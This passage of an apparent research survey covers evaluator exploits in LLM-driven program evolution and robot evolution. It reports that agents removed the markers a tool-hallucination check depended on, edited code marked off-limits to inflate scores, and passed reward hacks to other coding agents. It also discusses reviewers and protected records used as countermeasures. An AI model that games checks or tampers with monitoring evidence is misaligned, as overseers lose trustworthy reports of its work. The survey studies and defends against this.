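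The researchers scored each agent on three programming tasks, with a maximum score of 2. To detect invented tool use, the agent's code added markers to the record whenever a tool actually ran. If the same markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model had imitated a tool call. The researchers hid the checking functions from the agents and told the agents not to change the markers.

The run lasted 150 iterations. One agent, node 96, reached 1.67 without gaming the measure. Its ancestors first improved how tool calls were recorded to better detect invented ones, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented results from the output. Deleting them also removes what the check is meant to detect, but presumably stops the agent from relying on false results, so this seems to be a partial solution.

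Another agent, node 114, got a perfect score of 2.0 after two modifications. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, so the model could keep making up tool results undetected. As in the pole and jumper examples, the exploit was simpler than the partial solution and scored higher.

The archive kept both agents, so node 96 remained available as a parent despite node 114's perfect score. Node 114 had only a small advantage in parent selection. If selection were exactly proportional to score and both agents had the same number of children, node 114 would become a parent about 1.2 times as often. But if the exploit's descendants filled the archive, so that node 96 was alongside 99 agents scoring 2.0, it would have less than a 1% chance of being the next parent. A rule that returned the top scorer would have returned node 114. The team identified the exploit by looking at what the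 agent had changed.

Zhang and colleagues report that hiding the checking functions from the agent made gaming less frequent, but they give no rates. Node 114 shows that hiding the functions wasn't enough, because the agent could still edit the code that supplied their evidence.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search involves a tension between control and creativity. In ordinary search, the designer rewards something close to the desired result, such as a classifier's accuracy. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions that might eventually lead to something valuable, and the reward may bear little resemblance to it. Biological evolution favoured only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. It also produced humans whose own goals can conflict with survival and reproduction, as when they overeat or use birth control.

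This indirectness makes the results hard to steer. Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop a certain technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything, including discoveries that could help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they may study and share, which is safer but probably slows progress. They consider it an open question how much a given amount of control reduces creativity.

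Ofria's experiment supports their claim that control is difficult, since two reasonable ways of enforcing his simple rule failed. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) makes the related argument that guidance for open-ended systems needs continual updating, because constraints that suit an early stage can stop working later. Ofria's first test stopped working in this way, but his second repair, which tracked replication rates along each lineage, held.

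In POET, the range of courses and the fixed body limit both what can go wrong and what can evolve. Clune, one of POET's developers, writes in *AI-GAs* (2019) that the test world was too simple to produce great diversity. A richer world would allow more kinds of solution but probably contain more faults to exploit.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the tension between preventing exploits and preserving creativity most directly. Stopping agents from editing the code that records tool use would have blocked node 114's exploit, but it would also have blocked the first step toward node 96, whose ancestors improved that same recording. A second record, kept outside the agents' reach, would have avoided this conflict, because the agents could have edited their own records freely while the check relied on the protected one. Some controls therefore restrict creativity much less than others, and protecting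 the evidence seems to be one of the less restrictive ones.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An open-ended system still needs some way to decide which new things are worth pursuing. Numerical measures of novelty can reward endless trivial variation, such as poles of slightly different lengths. OMNI, an earlier project led by Jenny Zhang, uses a language model to predict which new tasks people would find interesting, given what an agent can already do. Because the model has learned from a great deal of human writing, it might well classify a longer pole as a trivial variation. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, also uses language models to write new environments as code.

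But the model then becomes an evaluator, which a search can exploit like any other. The archive of fooling images filled with pictures that a neural network labelled confidently but people couldn't recognise. A search for tasks that a language model approves of might similarly find ones that only sound new. The risk would be greater if agents described their own work to the judge, because selection would favour persuasive descriptions. Using the judge only to accept or reject tasks would remove the reward for extreme ratings, though it could still accept some tasks wrongly.

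Even a judge that matched human opinion perfectly would not reliably favour intended solutions. Many people would choose the somersaulting pole if asked which creature in the jumping contest was more interesting.

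## Program evolution with language models

Most systems that evolve programs with a language model keep the evolutionary loop fixed and use the model only to mutate programs. Classical mutation changes a program at random and often breaks it, whereas a language model can read the program and make the kind of change a programmer might make. The Darwin Gödel Machine also lets agents rewrite the code that makes these changes.

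FunSearch evolved single functions in this way and found better constructions for the cap set problem in combinatorics. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve evolves whole codebases, and OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation of it.

### Parents and examples

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, describe the loop that AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share:

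1. Pick a parent program from a database, favouring high scores.
2. Write a prompt that contains the parent's code, a description of the problem and usually some other stored programs as examples.
3. Ask the language model for an edit to the parent.
4. Run the edited program and score it with the evaluator.
5. Store the program with its score, and start again.

A run repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. An exploit can spread as a parent by passing its flaw-exploiting code to its offspring, as in any evolutionary search. It can also spread as an example in a prompt by influencing edits to programs that don't descend from it. In the jumping contest, the model could turn a jumper into a pole because the prompt included a pole as an example.

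Parent selection can strongly favor the highest scorer. Ishibashi and colleagues ran OpenEvolve and a system of their own with five islands of at most five programs each. The parent came from the top fifth by score with 70% probability, and otherwise from the rest. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program. That program is the parent 70% of the time regardless of the size of its lead, compared with 36% under pairwise tournaments.

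Suppose one program on an island is an exploit, all its offspring inherit the flaw, and each one replaces a program without the flaw.

| Exploits on the island | Chance that the next parent is an exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 77.5% |
| 3 | 85% |
| 4 | 92.5% |

On average, the exploit fills the island after about five new programs there, or about 25 across the whole run if the five islands take turns. Every 50 programs, each island copied its best programs to its neighbours in a ring, so the exploit would reach all five islands within two migrations. It could fill them all after roughly 125 programs. Each OpenEvolve run in this comparison produced about 1,500.

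The prompts can speed up the exploit's spread. Each prompt included the three highest-scoring programs and two more chosen for variety. If all five come from the parent's island, every prompt for that island contains the exploit once the island has stored it. If the model copied the exploit into half of the edits to other parents, the share of offspring with it would start at 85% instead of 70%. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit with an inflated score can dominate parent selection, and their system uses a second agent to reject suspected exploits.

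### The KV-cache study

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores some numbers for every token (a word or part of a word) and uses them while writing its answer. For long prompts, this store, called the KV cache, can take up as much memory as the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for programs that decide which tokens to discard from the cache.

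Each candidate had one function that rated every token's importance and another that chose which tokens to keep. The evaluator applied the candidate to a small Llama model and measured the model's accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 long-text tasks such as finding a planted fact. The model scored 95.7 with its full cache. An intended solution would stay close to that score after discarding more than 80% of the cache.

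The team's best program rated tokens by three measures of the attention they receive. It scored about 91 with 83% of the cache discarded and 84.6 with 88% discarded. Evolution contributed little, because the researchers' starting program already scored 91.2 and the search added about 0.2.

They also tested whether the search could reach such a program from a more distant start, running four searches of 500 iterations each from a program based on five other measures. An earlier run from the same start had used three islands, a population of 200 and a temperature of 0.7 (a higher temperature makes a language model's output more random). They raised these settings for the new runs to increase diversity. The table gives scores with 88% of the cache supposedly discarded.

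| Islands | Population | Temperature | Score at first | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 28.9 | – |
| 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 95.6 | 68.2 |
| 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 20.6 | – |
| 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 95.6 | 27.0 |

The two scores of 95.6 were suspiciously close to the score with a full cache. The researchers checked the two programs and found that both kept every token. The original selection function sorted the tokens from least to most important, then returned only as many from the end of the list as the budget allowed. The language model had deleted the five characters that cut the list, and the evaluator did not count the tokens returned.

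The researchers restored the missing characters and tested both programs again. One scored 68.2, about as well as two published methods, which scored 67.2 and 69.2. The other scored 27.0, far below the worst published method, which scored 42.2. The exploit had hidden this difference because the ratings have no effect when a program keeps every token. Selection could therefore no longer improve the ratings, as in the GenProg run with the deleted target files.

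The earlier run with three islands scored 73.4 at the easier setting of 83%, and Poudel and colleagues report no exploit in it. One run is too few to show that the diversity settings made the exploit more likely. Those settings also failed to produce the intended kind of program. None of the programs in the four runs used any of the three attention measures from the team's best program, although the code made all three available.

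### A better program displaced

A separate run used 12 islands and a population of 600 for 1,500 iterations. Its starting program named the three attention measures in the part of the code that the model was supposed to edit. By iteration 1,073, the highest-scoring program used exactly those three measures and scored 90.70, within about half a point of the team's best, while discarding 83% of the cache.

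By iteration 1,264, the top program scored 95.61. It contained the same deletion as before, this time in a function that the researchers had marked as off-limits. OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file regardless of the markers, and its default prompt didn't mention them to the model. Poudel and colleagues report that the search did not retain the better program.

Each island had a MAP-Elites grid, which should protect a program from higher-scoring programs in other cells. The paper does not explain why the grids failed to separate the two kinds of program, but the grids' two descriptors may explain it. One was the length of the source code, divided into intervals, and the other was the similarity of the code in the editable region to other programs. The table compares a program with a copy that differs only by the deletion.

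| Measurement | Program that compresses | Copy with the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Source length (used in the grid) | Original length | Five characters shorter |
| Code in the editable region (used in the grid) | Same | Same |
| Share of tokens kept (not used) | 17% | 100% |

The two programs would almost always fall into the same cell, where the copy would win. The deletion also works with any way of rating tokens, so it could take over one cell after another, like the fault with overlapping blocks in the second jumping grid. The exploit arose in a different lineage on another island, so it could reach the better program's cell only by migrating or arising there again.

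The rule for choosing parents would also have favoured a newly discovered exploit, because it would have been both high-scoring and recent. The rule gave a program's score a weight of 0.7 and its recency a weight of 0.3.

The share of tokens kept would have separated the programs, because it measures what they do. But a designer who thought of measuring it could simply have rejected every program that kept too many tokens, and Poudel and colleagues later added that check to the evaluator.

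The researchers planned three long runs, but two stalled before saving any results. They say they cannot tell from the one completed run whether the search can reliably reach the better kind of program or just had a lucky lineage. They also used a mid-sized model with reasoning switched off, and they expect reasoning models to respect unenforced limits more often. They attribute the better program's displacement to the edit outside the permitted region, not to selection against that program. That edit created the exploit, but the exploit became the top program because the search ranked programs by score.

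The study had no comparison run without islands or grids, so it can't show whether they delayed the takeover. It does show that a search with 12 islands, a population of 600 and a grid on every island can still lose its best intended program to a five-character deletion.

### Convergence without selection

A population can also lose variety because the language model keeps making the same kinds of edit. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied this in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They gave a model a program, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid answer and repeated this 300 times. The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid.

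They counted the distinct programs and distinct structures in each chain. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right. The main experiment used 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. Of the 150 chains, 71% visited fewer than 100 distinct programs and 87% visited fewer than 20 structures. For most wordings, the counts levelled off after 50 to 100 steps.

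The wording of the requests mattered a great deal. The table compares four of them with classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code. Results for each request are averaged over 30 chains.

| Source of mutations | Distinct programs | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Classical mutation | About 270 | About 143 |
| Model asked for exploratory modifications | 269 | 140 |
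| Model asked for minor but meaningful modifications | 52 | 6 |
| Model asked for slight restructuring | 44 | 16 |
| Model asked for a small mutation | 52 | 1.7 |

Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. In a comparison of models, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran only one chain for each combination of model and request in this comparison.

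No score was involved, so neither an exploit nor a deceptive local optimum can explain the convergence. Random mutation can in principle restore structures that a takeover has removed, but a model that keeps returning to a few familiar ones may never do so. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running such chains before a search to find a request that keeps the model producing new structures.

They studied only one small language, which is unlikely to be common in training data, and compared the programs' code rather than their behavior. They also leave open whether selection would lead a model away from familiar structures or keep it using them.

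### Many programs, one idea

A model may keep writing different programs that all rest on the same idea. In *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in searches that designed molecules, selected nodes for monitoring a network, and sped up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors.

A run counted as strong evidence of collapse if its best result was well below a known reference solution, it had stopped improving with at least 30% of its budget left, and its best candidates relied on very few ideas. Of 161 runs, 55.3% met this standard, and 78.3% showed either strong or weaker evidence of collapse.

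For the kernels, Ran and colleagues defined an idea as a way of breaking up the computation, which they call a route. They calculated the effective number of routes from entropy, as described earlier for lineages. Among the ten fastest kernels in each run, this number averaged 1.03 to 1.14 for the four main language models, so nearly all of those kernels used the same route. Their code still varied. On a scale from 0 (identical code) to 1 (no shared fragments), the average difference between kernels was 0.55 to 0.72 for three of the models and 0.31 for the fourth.

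In 64 of 80 kernel runs, the search ended with at most two effective routes and a kernel that took at least twice as long to run as an expert's. This may be partly because the search usually tried only a few more kernels on a new route if the first was slower than the current best. The expert's route almost always started out slower, which put it in the same position as the creature with half a spring leg. Ran and colleagues point out that they observed an association and did not test the cause.

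A search that relies on one idea can still succeed. On a simpler kernel task, all 25 runs produced kernels that took less than half as long to run as the expert's, and 24 of those runs ended with at most two routes.

These runs were stuck below the reference solution. The same test would miss a takeover by a high-scoring exploit. If every kernel in a run used an exploit to get an impossibly high measured speed, the run would be ahead of the expert and fail the first condition, so it would not count as collapsed.

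Ran and colleagues also tried adding hints to the search. In the molecule task, they named the principle behind the reference solutions partway through the search. This raised DeepSeek's average best score from 3.998 to 4.699, the best known score, but did not help GPT-5.4 or Qwen. In the kernel task, a similar hint improved 13 of 41 runs and made 9 worse.

### Mixing models

Since each model has its own habits, several models together might cover more possibilities. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) tested this in *DEI* using Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other in shared memory. They ran MAP-Elites on four computers, each with a different language model, and let the computers exchange their best programs. The grid's descriptors were how much memory a program touched and the product of its length and lifespan. All conditions used about the same total number of model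 calls.

| Search | Grid cells filled |
|---|---|
| One computer, one model | 63.0% |
| Four computers, same model | 59.0% |
| Four computers, four different models | 80.6% |

Four copies of one model filled no more cells than a single computer, so the gain came from mixing the models. The best programs from the mixed search beat or tied with more human-written opponents, although some differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The experiment covered only one game and a few runs. The paper is also inconsistent about which search scored highest on a combined measure of quality and coverage. Its results table ranks the mixed search first, but a figure caption ranks the four copies first.

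Mixing helped less in the molecule searches. Ran and colleagues found that having two models propose molecules together raised the average best score from 4.028 to 4.165, still well below 4.699, and the best molecules remained concentrated on a few basic structures. They also tried higher temperatures, web searches and proposals that ignored the parents. Across 65 runs with these and other sources of diversity, 53.8% showed strong evidence of collapse, about the same as before.

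The two results may differ because the Core War grid gave unusual programs a cell even if they were weak, while Ran and colleagues measured variety among the 50 highest-scoring molecules.

Neither experiment involved an exploit, and different models would still face the same evaluator.

### What AlphaEvolve users report

In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months and ran more than 2,300 experiments on their own research problems. They describe reward hacking, their term for exploits, as a frequent failure but don't report how often it happened. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which develops the system, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

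AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but its programs can still make it return wrong results. One participant reported a program that defined its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". An evaluator that checked the length of such a list could get the wrong number. Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating.

To identify exploits, the mathematicians looked at the mathematical objects that the programs produced, pictures of those objects, and the curve of scores over time. They rarely found exploits by reading the programs, which could run to more than 1,000 lines. Many started with a short trial run, looked for loopholes, changed the problem or the evaluator, and started again. An automated reviewer checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began, but new ones appeared during the search. The participants still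 found new results and published several papers.

### Searches without selection

The value of islands, archives and careful parent selection also depends on how well a search does without them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. The first samples many programs independently from a model and keeps the best. The second generates programs in batches and includes a random selection of working programs from the previous batch in the model's prompt. Neither method uses scores to choose what goes into the prompt.

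The researchers gave each of the three methods a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. They also ran all three on ten optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per task.

| Method | Matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, mathematics | Matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result | Beat ShinkaEvolve, optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent programs | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
| Batches | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 |
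| ShinkaEvolve | – | 3 of 9 | – |

The comparison is limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, due to the cost, and AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget. Still, the results give little evidence that the more elaborate search was worth its complexity on these tasks. Changing the problem mattered more. When they reformulated one problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods improved their result from 0.3521 to 0.3482 (lower is better).

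They also found that the highest-scoring design may owe its score partly to luck. In another test, the methods produced procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, and the researchers picked the procedure from each method that scored best on a small set of questions. On a newer set, the accuracy of these procedures fell by more than 10 points, compared with only about five for a simple majority vote, which nobody had selected for its score.

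Gideoni and colleagues did not study exploits, but independent sampling makes a takeover impossible because no program is used to produce another. If 1% of the programs a model writes contain an exploit, 1,000 samples will include about ten exploits and 990 other programs, however high the exploits score. In the batch method, an exploit could still spread if the model copied it more often than the other examples, but a high score would not make it appear in the prompts more often. Both methods would still return an exploit as their best result. A designer who noticed the exploit and repaired the evaluator could then rescore the remaining programs without running a new search.

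## Checking and repairing the evaluation

Diversity methods can keep a jumper in the population, but most searches will still return the pole as their result. The alternative is to change the evaluation so that the pole scores lower than the jumper. Ordinary selection, which would otherwise have spread the exploit, then removes it.

Roboticists have dealt with this problem for decades, because a simulator exploit usually fails on a real robot.

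### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between how well a robot performs in simulation and how well it performs in the real world. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) measured it on a four-legged robot with eight motors. Two numbers set the robot's gait, and the score was the distance it covered in ten seconds. In ten runs of evolution in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm. On the real robot, the same gaits averaged only 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm.

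Because only two numbers defined a gait, the team could map all the possible gaits, using 5,500 trials each in simulation and on the real robot. The simulated map had four main peaks, but the real one had only one important peak. Some gaits with high simulated scores hardly worked in reality. Many others covered more than 900 mm in both, about as far as hand-tuned gaits. Intended solutions were therefore easy to find, but their simulated scores did not distinguish them from gaits that failed on the real robot. Mouret and colleagues attribute most of the difference between simulation and reality to feet that slip differently on the real robot and to fast, unstable gaits, where small errors in the simulation grow quickly.

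### Adding noise

One remedy is to add noise to the simulation so that controllers can't rely on its details. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* with the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 cm across. They measured how much its sensors and motors varied, then evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, the measured amount and twice that amount. They did five runs at each noise level for avoiding obstacles and five for finding a lamp. They then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored each one out of ten for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation.

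| Noise in the simulation | Average match, avoiding obstacles | Average match, finding the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but some of the failures show why the amount of noise matters, since noise can remove one kind of exploit and make another possible. Without noise, one simulated robot circled the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and because its controller ignored one side, it ran into things. With double noise, another controller reached the lamp in simulation only because random errors sometimes raised the readings of both light sensors at once, which drove the robot forward. The real sensors were too steady for this, so the real robot mostly jittered from side to side.

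*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) developed the idea into a general method. The designer chooses a small set of features that the task needs, such as how a sensor responds to a nearby wall, and models them reasonably well. The designer varies everything else randomly, so a controller that depends on any of it can't reliably score well. This requires knowing which features to trust, but not foreseeing each flaw. Jakobi's hypothesis is that controllers that reliably score well in such a simulation will work in reality, however crude the simulation is. It held in two experiments, one in which a Khepera robot had to remember something and one in which a robot had to steer toward a triangle rather than a square.

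Simulator noise has also worked outside the laboratory. Duarte, Costa and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots*, evolved controllers for up to ten small boats. Their simulator left out fluid dynamics, but it varied the motors, sensor errors and water currents by amounts based on observations of the real boats. Each controller's score was its average over ten trials under different conditions. On open water, the boats did about as well as in simulation on all four tasks.

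Mouret and colleagues object that Jakobi gives no general way to decide what to vary or by how much. They consider this especially hard for legged robots. A walking robot must rely on contact with the ground, which is one of the things simulators model worst.

### The transferability approach

Mouret and colleagues use a few tests on the real robot to learn where the simulation is wrong:

1. Evolve a population of 40 gaits in simulation.
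2. Every 20 generations, try the gait that differs most from the others on the real robot, and measure how far its path departs from the simulated one.
3. Use these measurements to predict the mismatch for every other gait from three facts about its simulated behaviour: the distance covered, the average height of the body and the final heading.
4. Select for both a high simulated score and a low predicted mismatch.
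5. After 200 generations, discard the gaits whose predicted mismatch is too large and return the highest scorer among the rest.

The prediction is an average of the measured mismatches that gives more weight to similar gaits. Step 4 uses Pareto selection, so an exploit with an enormous score can stay in the population. Step 5 stops the search from returning it if the prediction is right.

With about ten real tests per run, the approach found gaits that covered nearly the same distance in reality as in simulation. On the real robot, these gaits went farther than those from every other method compared (p ≤ 0.006). One of those methods adjusted the best simulated gait on the real robot for ten more steps, and another evolved gaits entirely on the robot, using 20 tests. The approach didn't find the best possible gait, which would have covered about 1,500 mm.

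The team also tried using real tests to predict the distance itself, but this worked no better than evolving on the robot. Predicting distances from a handful of tests amounts to building a new simulator. Mouret and colleagues think a mismatch is easier to predict because a simple rule may be enough, such as distrusting any gait that throws the robot high into the air.

Nygaard, Martin and colleagues (2018) point out in *Real-World Evolution Adapts Robot Morphology and Control to Hardware Limitations* that selecting for behaviour the simulator gets right may favour simple, slow movements, because these are the easiest to simulate. They avoided the gap between simulation and reality by evolving gaits and leg lengths directly on a robot that can adjust its own legs. Each experiment had only 192 tests of up to a minute. Longer searches on hardware quickly become impractical, and Jakobi cites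 a run that took 65 hours to evolve a Khepera robot that could drive around without collisions.

Comparing simulation with reality exposes faults in the simulator, but not a badly chosen score. For example, Sims's creatures that launched themselves by knocking their own blocks together would stay on the ground in reality. But the somersaulting pole would fall over just as it does in simulation, so the predicted mismatch between the two would be very small.

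### Invalid results and low scores

A program has no real robot to compare it with, but the designer can often check its output directly. In circle packing, a common test for systems that evolve programs, the program must fit 26 circles without overlap into a square with sides of length 1, and the score is the sum of their radii. A checker can confirm from the coordinates that no circle overlaps another or crosses the edge of the square.

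No valid packing can score above √(26/π), or about 2.88, so any higher score must come from an exploit or a bug. This limit holds because the circles' total area is at most 1, and for a given total area the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are equal.

The checker can give a bad packing a low score or reject it as invalid. The choice makes little difference in tournaments on total score, because a candidate with a score of zero loses to any valid one. Under other methods, a low-scoring candidate can still produce offspring. MAP-Elites keeps it if its cell is empty, novelty search ignores its score, and lexicase selection picks it if it is the best on whichever test comes first. OpenEvolve might show it to the language model as an example chosen for variety. A rejected candidate can't enter a cell, produce offspring or appear in a prompt. After their KV-cache study, Poudel and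 colleagues added a check of this kind, which rejects programs that keep too many tokens.

A penalty can also be too small. Suppose the score deducts half the depth of every overlap. If two touching circles each grow by 0.01 in radius, they overlap by 0.02, so the score loses 0.01 to the penalty but gains 0.02 from the larger sum of the radii. The search would then favor overlapping circles.

But early in a search, almost every packing may have a slight overlap, and rejecting them all would leave little to breed from. The checker could instead shrink the circles until they fit and score the result. A packing that is merely poor should get a low score, so that the search can still improve on it. Rejection makes more sense when the score can't be trusted.

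### The Vesper experiment

Simple checks of a program's output miss some exploits, so in Vesper, the system that Ishibashi and colleagues built, a second coding agent reads each program after it has been scored. If this agent decides that the program exploits the evaluator instead of solving the problem, the program can't become a parent.

The team tested Vesper on circle packing, with two runs per condition and 40 million tokens per run. Either gpt-5.2-codex or the cheaper, weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote the programs. In conditions with a reviewer, the reviewer was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini. In half the conditions, the agents could look up earlier attempts in a database.

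| Model | Database | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged as exploits | Highest raw score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | No | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Stronger | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| Stronger | Yes | No | 742 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| Weaker | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
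| Weaker | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| Weaker | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| Weaker | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

Each score is the better of two runs. For comparison, AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358, and the best human result was 2.6340. In the conditions without a reviewer, the team excluded every score above 3 afterwards. This cutoff can't exclude a valid packing, but it would miss a program that raised its score a little by letting circles overlap.

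Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. The difference between these two models is unlikely to be chance. If the weaker model had exploited the evaluator in 7.8% of its programs, the probability of finding no exploits in two runs of 101 programs each would be less than one in a million. The weaker model was reviewing its own work and might have missed some exploits, but its runs without a reviewer didn't produce any impossible scores either. Still, results from two models made by one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

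The paper also claims that once an exploit dominates parent selection, the rest of the search becomes "effectively meaningless". The results don't support such a strong claim, because an exploit evidently doesn't always prevent a search from producing an excellent solution. Without a reviewer, the highest raw scores exceeded ten billion, yet the best valid packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best one with a reviewer.

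But the results don't show that the exploit was harmless. The table doesn't show whether the best packing came before or after the exploit. The stronger model matched the best human result after about 3.9 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so the search may have been nearly finished when the exploit appeared. The exploit and the best packing may also have come from different runs. The best packings in several conditions had almost identical scores, which suggests that there was little left to gain. A better test would use a harder problem and compare the valid programs from before and after the first exploit.

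An exploit may also do less damage here than in classical evolution, because a coding agent that receives one as its parent can read the code, notice the problem and write a proper packing instead. Random mutation would almost never do this.

The paper's text and table differ in two places. The text lists 29 exploits among 352 programs (8.2%), while the table lists 26 among 338 (7.8%). The table's figures are averages, so the text may describe one of the two runs. According to the text, the stronger model did better with the reviewer. But in the table, the reviewer made no difference to the best score without the database, and the score was lower with the reviewer and database together.

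Reviewing used up tokens, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs. The weaker model scored lower with the reviewer than without it, which Ishibashi and colleagues attribute to the tokens used for reviewing. But the weaker model produced only three to nine fewer programs per run, and there were only two runs, so chance seems at least as likely an explanation.

A reviewer can stop an exploit from spreading without catching every instance of it. In pairwise tournaments, it needs to reject more than half of the exploit's offspring, which has the same effect as mutation breaking the exploit that often. This works only if the reviewer's misses are random. A reviewer that doesn't recognise a particular trick will probably miss it in the offspring too, and selection will then favour that trick. In a system that keeps its best programs, an exploit could spread after a single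 miss.

### Recovering from a takeover

When a designer finds that poles have filled a population, the first step is to repair the evaluator, because otherwise mutation will soon produce another pole. The next step depends on which candidates the search has kept.

If some jumpers remain, the designer can delete the first pole and all its descendants. This may remove some descendants that lost the flaw and kept useful parts. In a search that uses a language model, it may also miss candidates that picked up the exploit from examples in prompts.

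Re-scoring every stored candidate with the repaired evaluator avoids both problems. It also takes far fewer tests than the original search. Re-scoring the archive of 13,000 gaits for the six-legged robot, for example, would take 13,000 tests, while producing it took 40 million. But re-scoring can't recover a candidate that the search has discarded. In the first jumping grid, it would rank the jumper first. In the second, faulty creatures had filled every cell, so there might be no jumper left.

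The designer then has to go back to an earlier population, which works only if someone saved one. Suppose a search saves its population every 50 generations but keeps only the latest three copies. If the poles took over more than 150 generations before anyone noticed, all three copies contain only poles. Keeping every copy avoids this. The designer can then find the last good copy by checking the middle one, then the middle of whichever half must contain the change, and so on. Ten checks are enough for 1,000 copies, as long as the exploit never disappeared after it arrived.

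If no earlier population was saved, the search can either restart from random candidates or continue from the poles. The repair removes the poles' advantage, but they may lack most of the parts a jumper needs.

### Evaluators that evolve with the candidates

Repairs of this kind depend on someone noticing the exploit. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) instead improves the evaluator throughout the search. The system evolves agents that write code, papers or proofs, along with other agents that judge the work. One judge stays in place for a set period, after which a challenger can replace it only by doing better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. Leniency toward the agents it scores therefore gives a judge no advantage.

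After each replacement, the system erases only the scores that depended on the old judge. It keeps the candidates and their output, and re-scores a candidate if the search returns to it. Replacements become rarer as the run goes on, which limits the re-scoring. If the run doubles in length between one replacement and the next, 1,000 evaluations lead to at most 2,000 re-scorings. Re-scoring everything after every evaluation would take about 500,000.

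The system can also test new judges on work that the previous judge accepted, rewarding them for rejecting it. This resembles the retraining on fooling images, which either failed to stop new fooling images or made the network reject many good pictures. Iacob and colleagues had a better result with papers, where the new reviewer was equally strict with human and AI authors. But the method treats everything the old judge accepted as a mistake, and some of it may have been good.

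On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the best agent from this search solved 82.1% of tasks that the search had never used, compared with 75.0% when the evaluator stayed fixed. An agent that had only learned to get high scores from its reviewer would be unlikely to do so well on those tasks. The evidence for paper writing is weaker. The acceptance rate rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but the panel consisted of AI judges, which may share weaknesses with the judge used in the search. A judge can also do very well on the known examples and still miss an exploit that none of them contains.

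### Exploits that spread between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams, where an exploit can spread without any evolutionary search. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) paired agents that had not learned any exploits with agents that had learned to pass tests without solving the problem. The exploits spread through shared code, shared memory and written plans, even from small models to much stronger ones. Agents differed greatly in how readily they adopted the exploits. After seeing ten examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

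On hard tasks, exploits sometimes kept spreading after the original source had left, and in some cases became more common. On the full set of tasks, genuine solutions generally diluted them. Hu and colleagues derive a threshold that explains the difference. Suppose that a small fraction x of the shared solutions are exploits, and that each agent sees k of them, chosen at random. The chance that it sees an exploit is about kx. If it then adopts the exploit with probability θ, it produces a new one with probability kθx. It produces a genuine solution with probability u. The exploits' share of the next round of solutions is therefore about

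x′ = (kθ/u) × x

The exploits spread if kθ/u is greater than 1 and die out if it is less. With five examples (k) and a 5% chance of adoption (θ), kθ/u is 0.5 when agents solve half of the tasks (u = 0.5), but 2.5 when they solve only a tenth (u = 0.1). The formula assumes that the examples are chosen at random. A search that fills its prompts with the highest scorers would show agents a high-scoring exploit much more often.

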